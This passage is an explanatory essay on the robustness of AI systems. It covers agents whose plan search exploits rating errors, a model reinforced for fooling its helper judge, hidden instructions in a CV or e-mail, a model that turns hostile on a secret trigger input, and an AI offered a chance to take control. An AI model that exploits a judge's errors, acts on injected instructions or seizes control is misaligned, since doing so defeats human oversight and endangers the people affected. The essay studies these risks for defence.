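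The hardest case is a system that chooses its own inputs. An agent decides which web pages to open and which plans to consider, so the behaviour of ChatGPT in 2023 is limited evidence about agents. If an agent searches millions of plans for the one it rates highest, it may choose a plan that scored well only because of an error in its ratings.

One reply is that a sensible agent would not plan this way. Someone who wants a million pounds starts with methods that have worked before and considers a few variations, rather than looking for the plan most likely to convince them that they have the money. In the earlier example, an agent that compared only 100 random plans would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a harmful one. But a wider search also finds better plans, so developers have a reason to build agents that search more.

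Training can also lead a model to exploit another model's errors. Many alignment methods use a helper model to judge the main model's answers, then reinforce whatever the helper rates highly, including answers that exploit its mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research institute FAR AI, rates this risk as high for methods that learn a model of human preferences and train against it, and low to medium for imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good behaviour. The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A main model with good aims isn't necessarily dangerous just because outsiders can trick it, whereas a faulty helper can give the main model bad aims. Robustness may therefore matter more in the helper than in the main model.

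### Avoiding bad inputs instead of withstanding them

A system can avoid a corrupting input only if it can recognise the danger before the input affects it. Pope imagines a genie who offers you a 30,000-word book, written to convince you as strongly as possible that it contains the solution to alignment. You have good reason to distrust the book before you open it, because you know where it came from.

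Developers can use the same kind of information. In CaMeL, for example, the planning model never receives the stranger's e-mail, so it doesn't have to judge whether the e-mail is safe. But a model that scores a CV has to read it, so it can't check for a hidden instruction without taking that instruction in as input, much as a virus scanner has to unpack a zip bomb to inspect it.

People also protect their judgement with rules they adopt in advance. A judge steps aside from a relative's case rather than relying on noticing the bias in time. This rule works because it is easy to check whether someone is a relative. Designers could write similar rules for an agent, such as a ban on making payments after it has read a stranger's message. For dangers that no designer foresaw, the AI would need its own preference for staying uncorrupted. Pope's evidence for such a preference includes sensible answers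 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave when asked about it. Those answers show that the models could describe the right behaviour, but they are not strong evidence that the models would follow it under attack.

The comparison with people has another weakness. When one person fails under pressure, others can often take over. But copies of an AI model, like the identical backups at NATS, will probably all fail on the same input.

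### One failure in a million

Suppose a hotel chain's chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in one conversation in a million, and each such answer costs £500 to put right. With ten million conversations a year, the chain can expect ten failures, costing £5,000 in total. Staff can apologise, compensate the guests and use the failures to improve the chatbot. Attackers could raise the failure rate, but the chain can limit the loss by requiring a person to approve large refunds.

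Now suppose an agent controls the floodgates of a dam, where one wrong decision could drown the people in the valley below. It makes a decision every minute, or about a million in two years. If each decision has a probability p of failing independently, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, this comes to about 63%. To keep the risk below 1%, p must be at most about one in 100 million. To establish this at the usual 95% confidence level, testers would need roughly 300 million decisions without a failure, under conditions like those at the dam.

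Additional safeguards can help, and *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) expects AI safety to depend on several layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea. But the layers add much less protection if the same unusual flood can mislead the agent and all its safeguards.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call situations like the chatbot's low-stakes and those like the dam's high-stakes. Good average performance is enough when no single action is catastrophic, but otherwise the worst case matters. On the podcast AXRP (2022), Daniel Ziegler credited this division of the alignment problem to the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano counts a situation as low-stakes if people care little about any small number of decisions, which gives them time to notice failures and retrain the system before much harm is done.

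In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith considers an AI that might be able to take control from people permanently. This case is harder than a flood, which engineers can at least simulate. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real opportunity to take control. Developers can't directly test whether the AI would refuse such an opportunity without risking that it accepts, and they can't try again if it succeeds. They have to infer how it would behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, which become scarcer as the AI becomes more capable.

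Carlsmith rejects the demand for good behaviour on every input, arguing that an AI has to be safe only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and that people sometimes get a hard task right the first time, as with the moon landing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith adds that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though adversarial examples can fool them.

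How much error is tolerable also depends on what the AI is for. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with great power and long-term goals of its own would need almost perfect goals, because it would pursue any mistake in them to an extreme. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could have quite strange motives and still be safe. But Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from an AI that is smarter than people and has strange motives. It is also hard to predict which dangerous inputs an AI will receive if attackers, or the AI itself, help choose them.

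### Never catastrophically bad

Christiano's work on worst-case performance offers a middle position, in which a system may give wrong answers but must never do anything catastrophic. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour to express this. If M(x) is what the model does on input x, there are two requirements:

- M(x) is acceptable for every x.
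- The model's average reward is high.

The first requirement resembles the no-harm standard for ordinary software but covers far fewer harms. For most inputs, many different responses are acceptable, often including a refusal to act. The second requirement rules out a model that meets the first by always refusing. Christiano also wants a definition of "acceptable" that doesn't make training much harder.

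In 2018 Christiano divided failures into two types. In a benign failure, the system performs badly on something unfamiliar, or an attacker misuses it. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but works towards the wrong goal. Christiano considered it unnecessary, and probably impossible, to prevent every benign failure, but hoped that developers could rule out malign ones even in the worst case. This narrower goal is more realistic, but it still allows benign failures, which can do as much harm. If an agent controlling a dam opens the floodgates, the valley floods whether the agent is incompetent or hostile, so the gates would still need mechanical limits.

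One way to pursue Christiano's goal is adversarial training, in which people or another model search for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour. To show how much such a search can miss, Christiano imagines a system whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A day's search would find 16 failures, and a search a thousand times longer would find only ten more.

Ziegler and colleagues tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, and paid people to find injuries that it missed. After they trained the classifier on these examples, people needed 44 minutes to find a new failure, up from 20. With a software tool that helped them search, they needed 26 minutes, up from 13. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. But people could still find failures, and in this task they could recognise one just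 by reading the story.

Some inputs are impossible for testers to produce. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular huge number that nobody can yet factor, and then turn hostile. Relaxed adversarial training tries to address this problem by letting the adversary describe such an input without producing it, or alter the model's internal numbers as if the input had arrived. Developers can then penalise the model if it would behave unacceptably. To do this reliably, they need to understand the model's internals well enough to tell which alterations correspond to situations that could occur.
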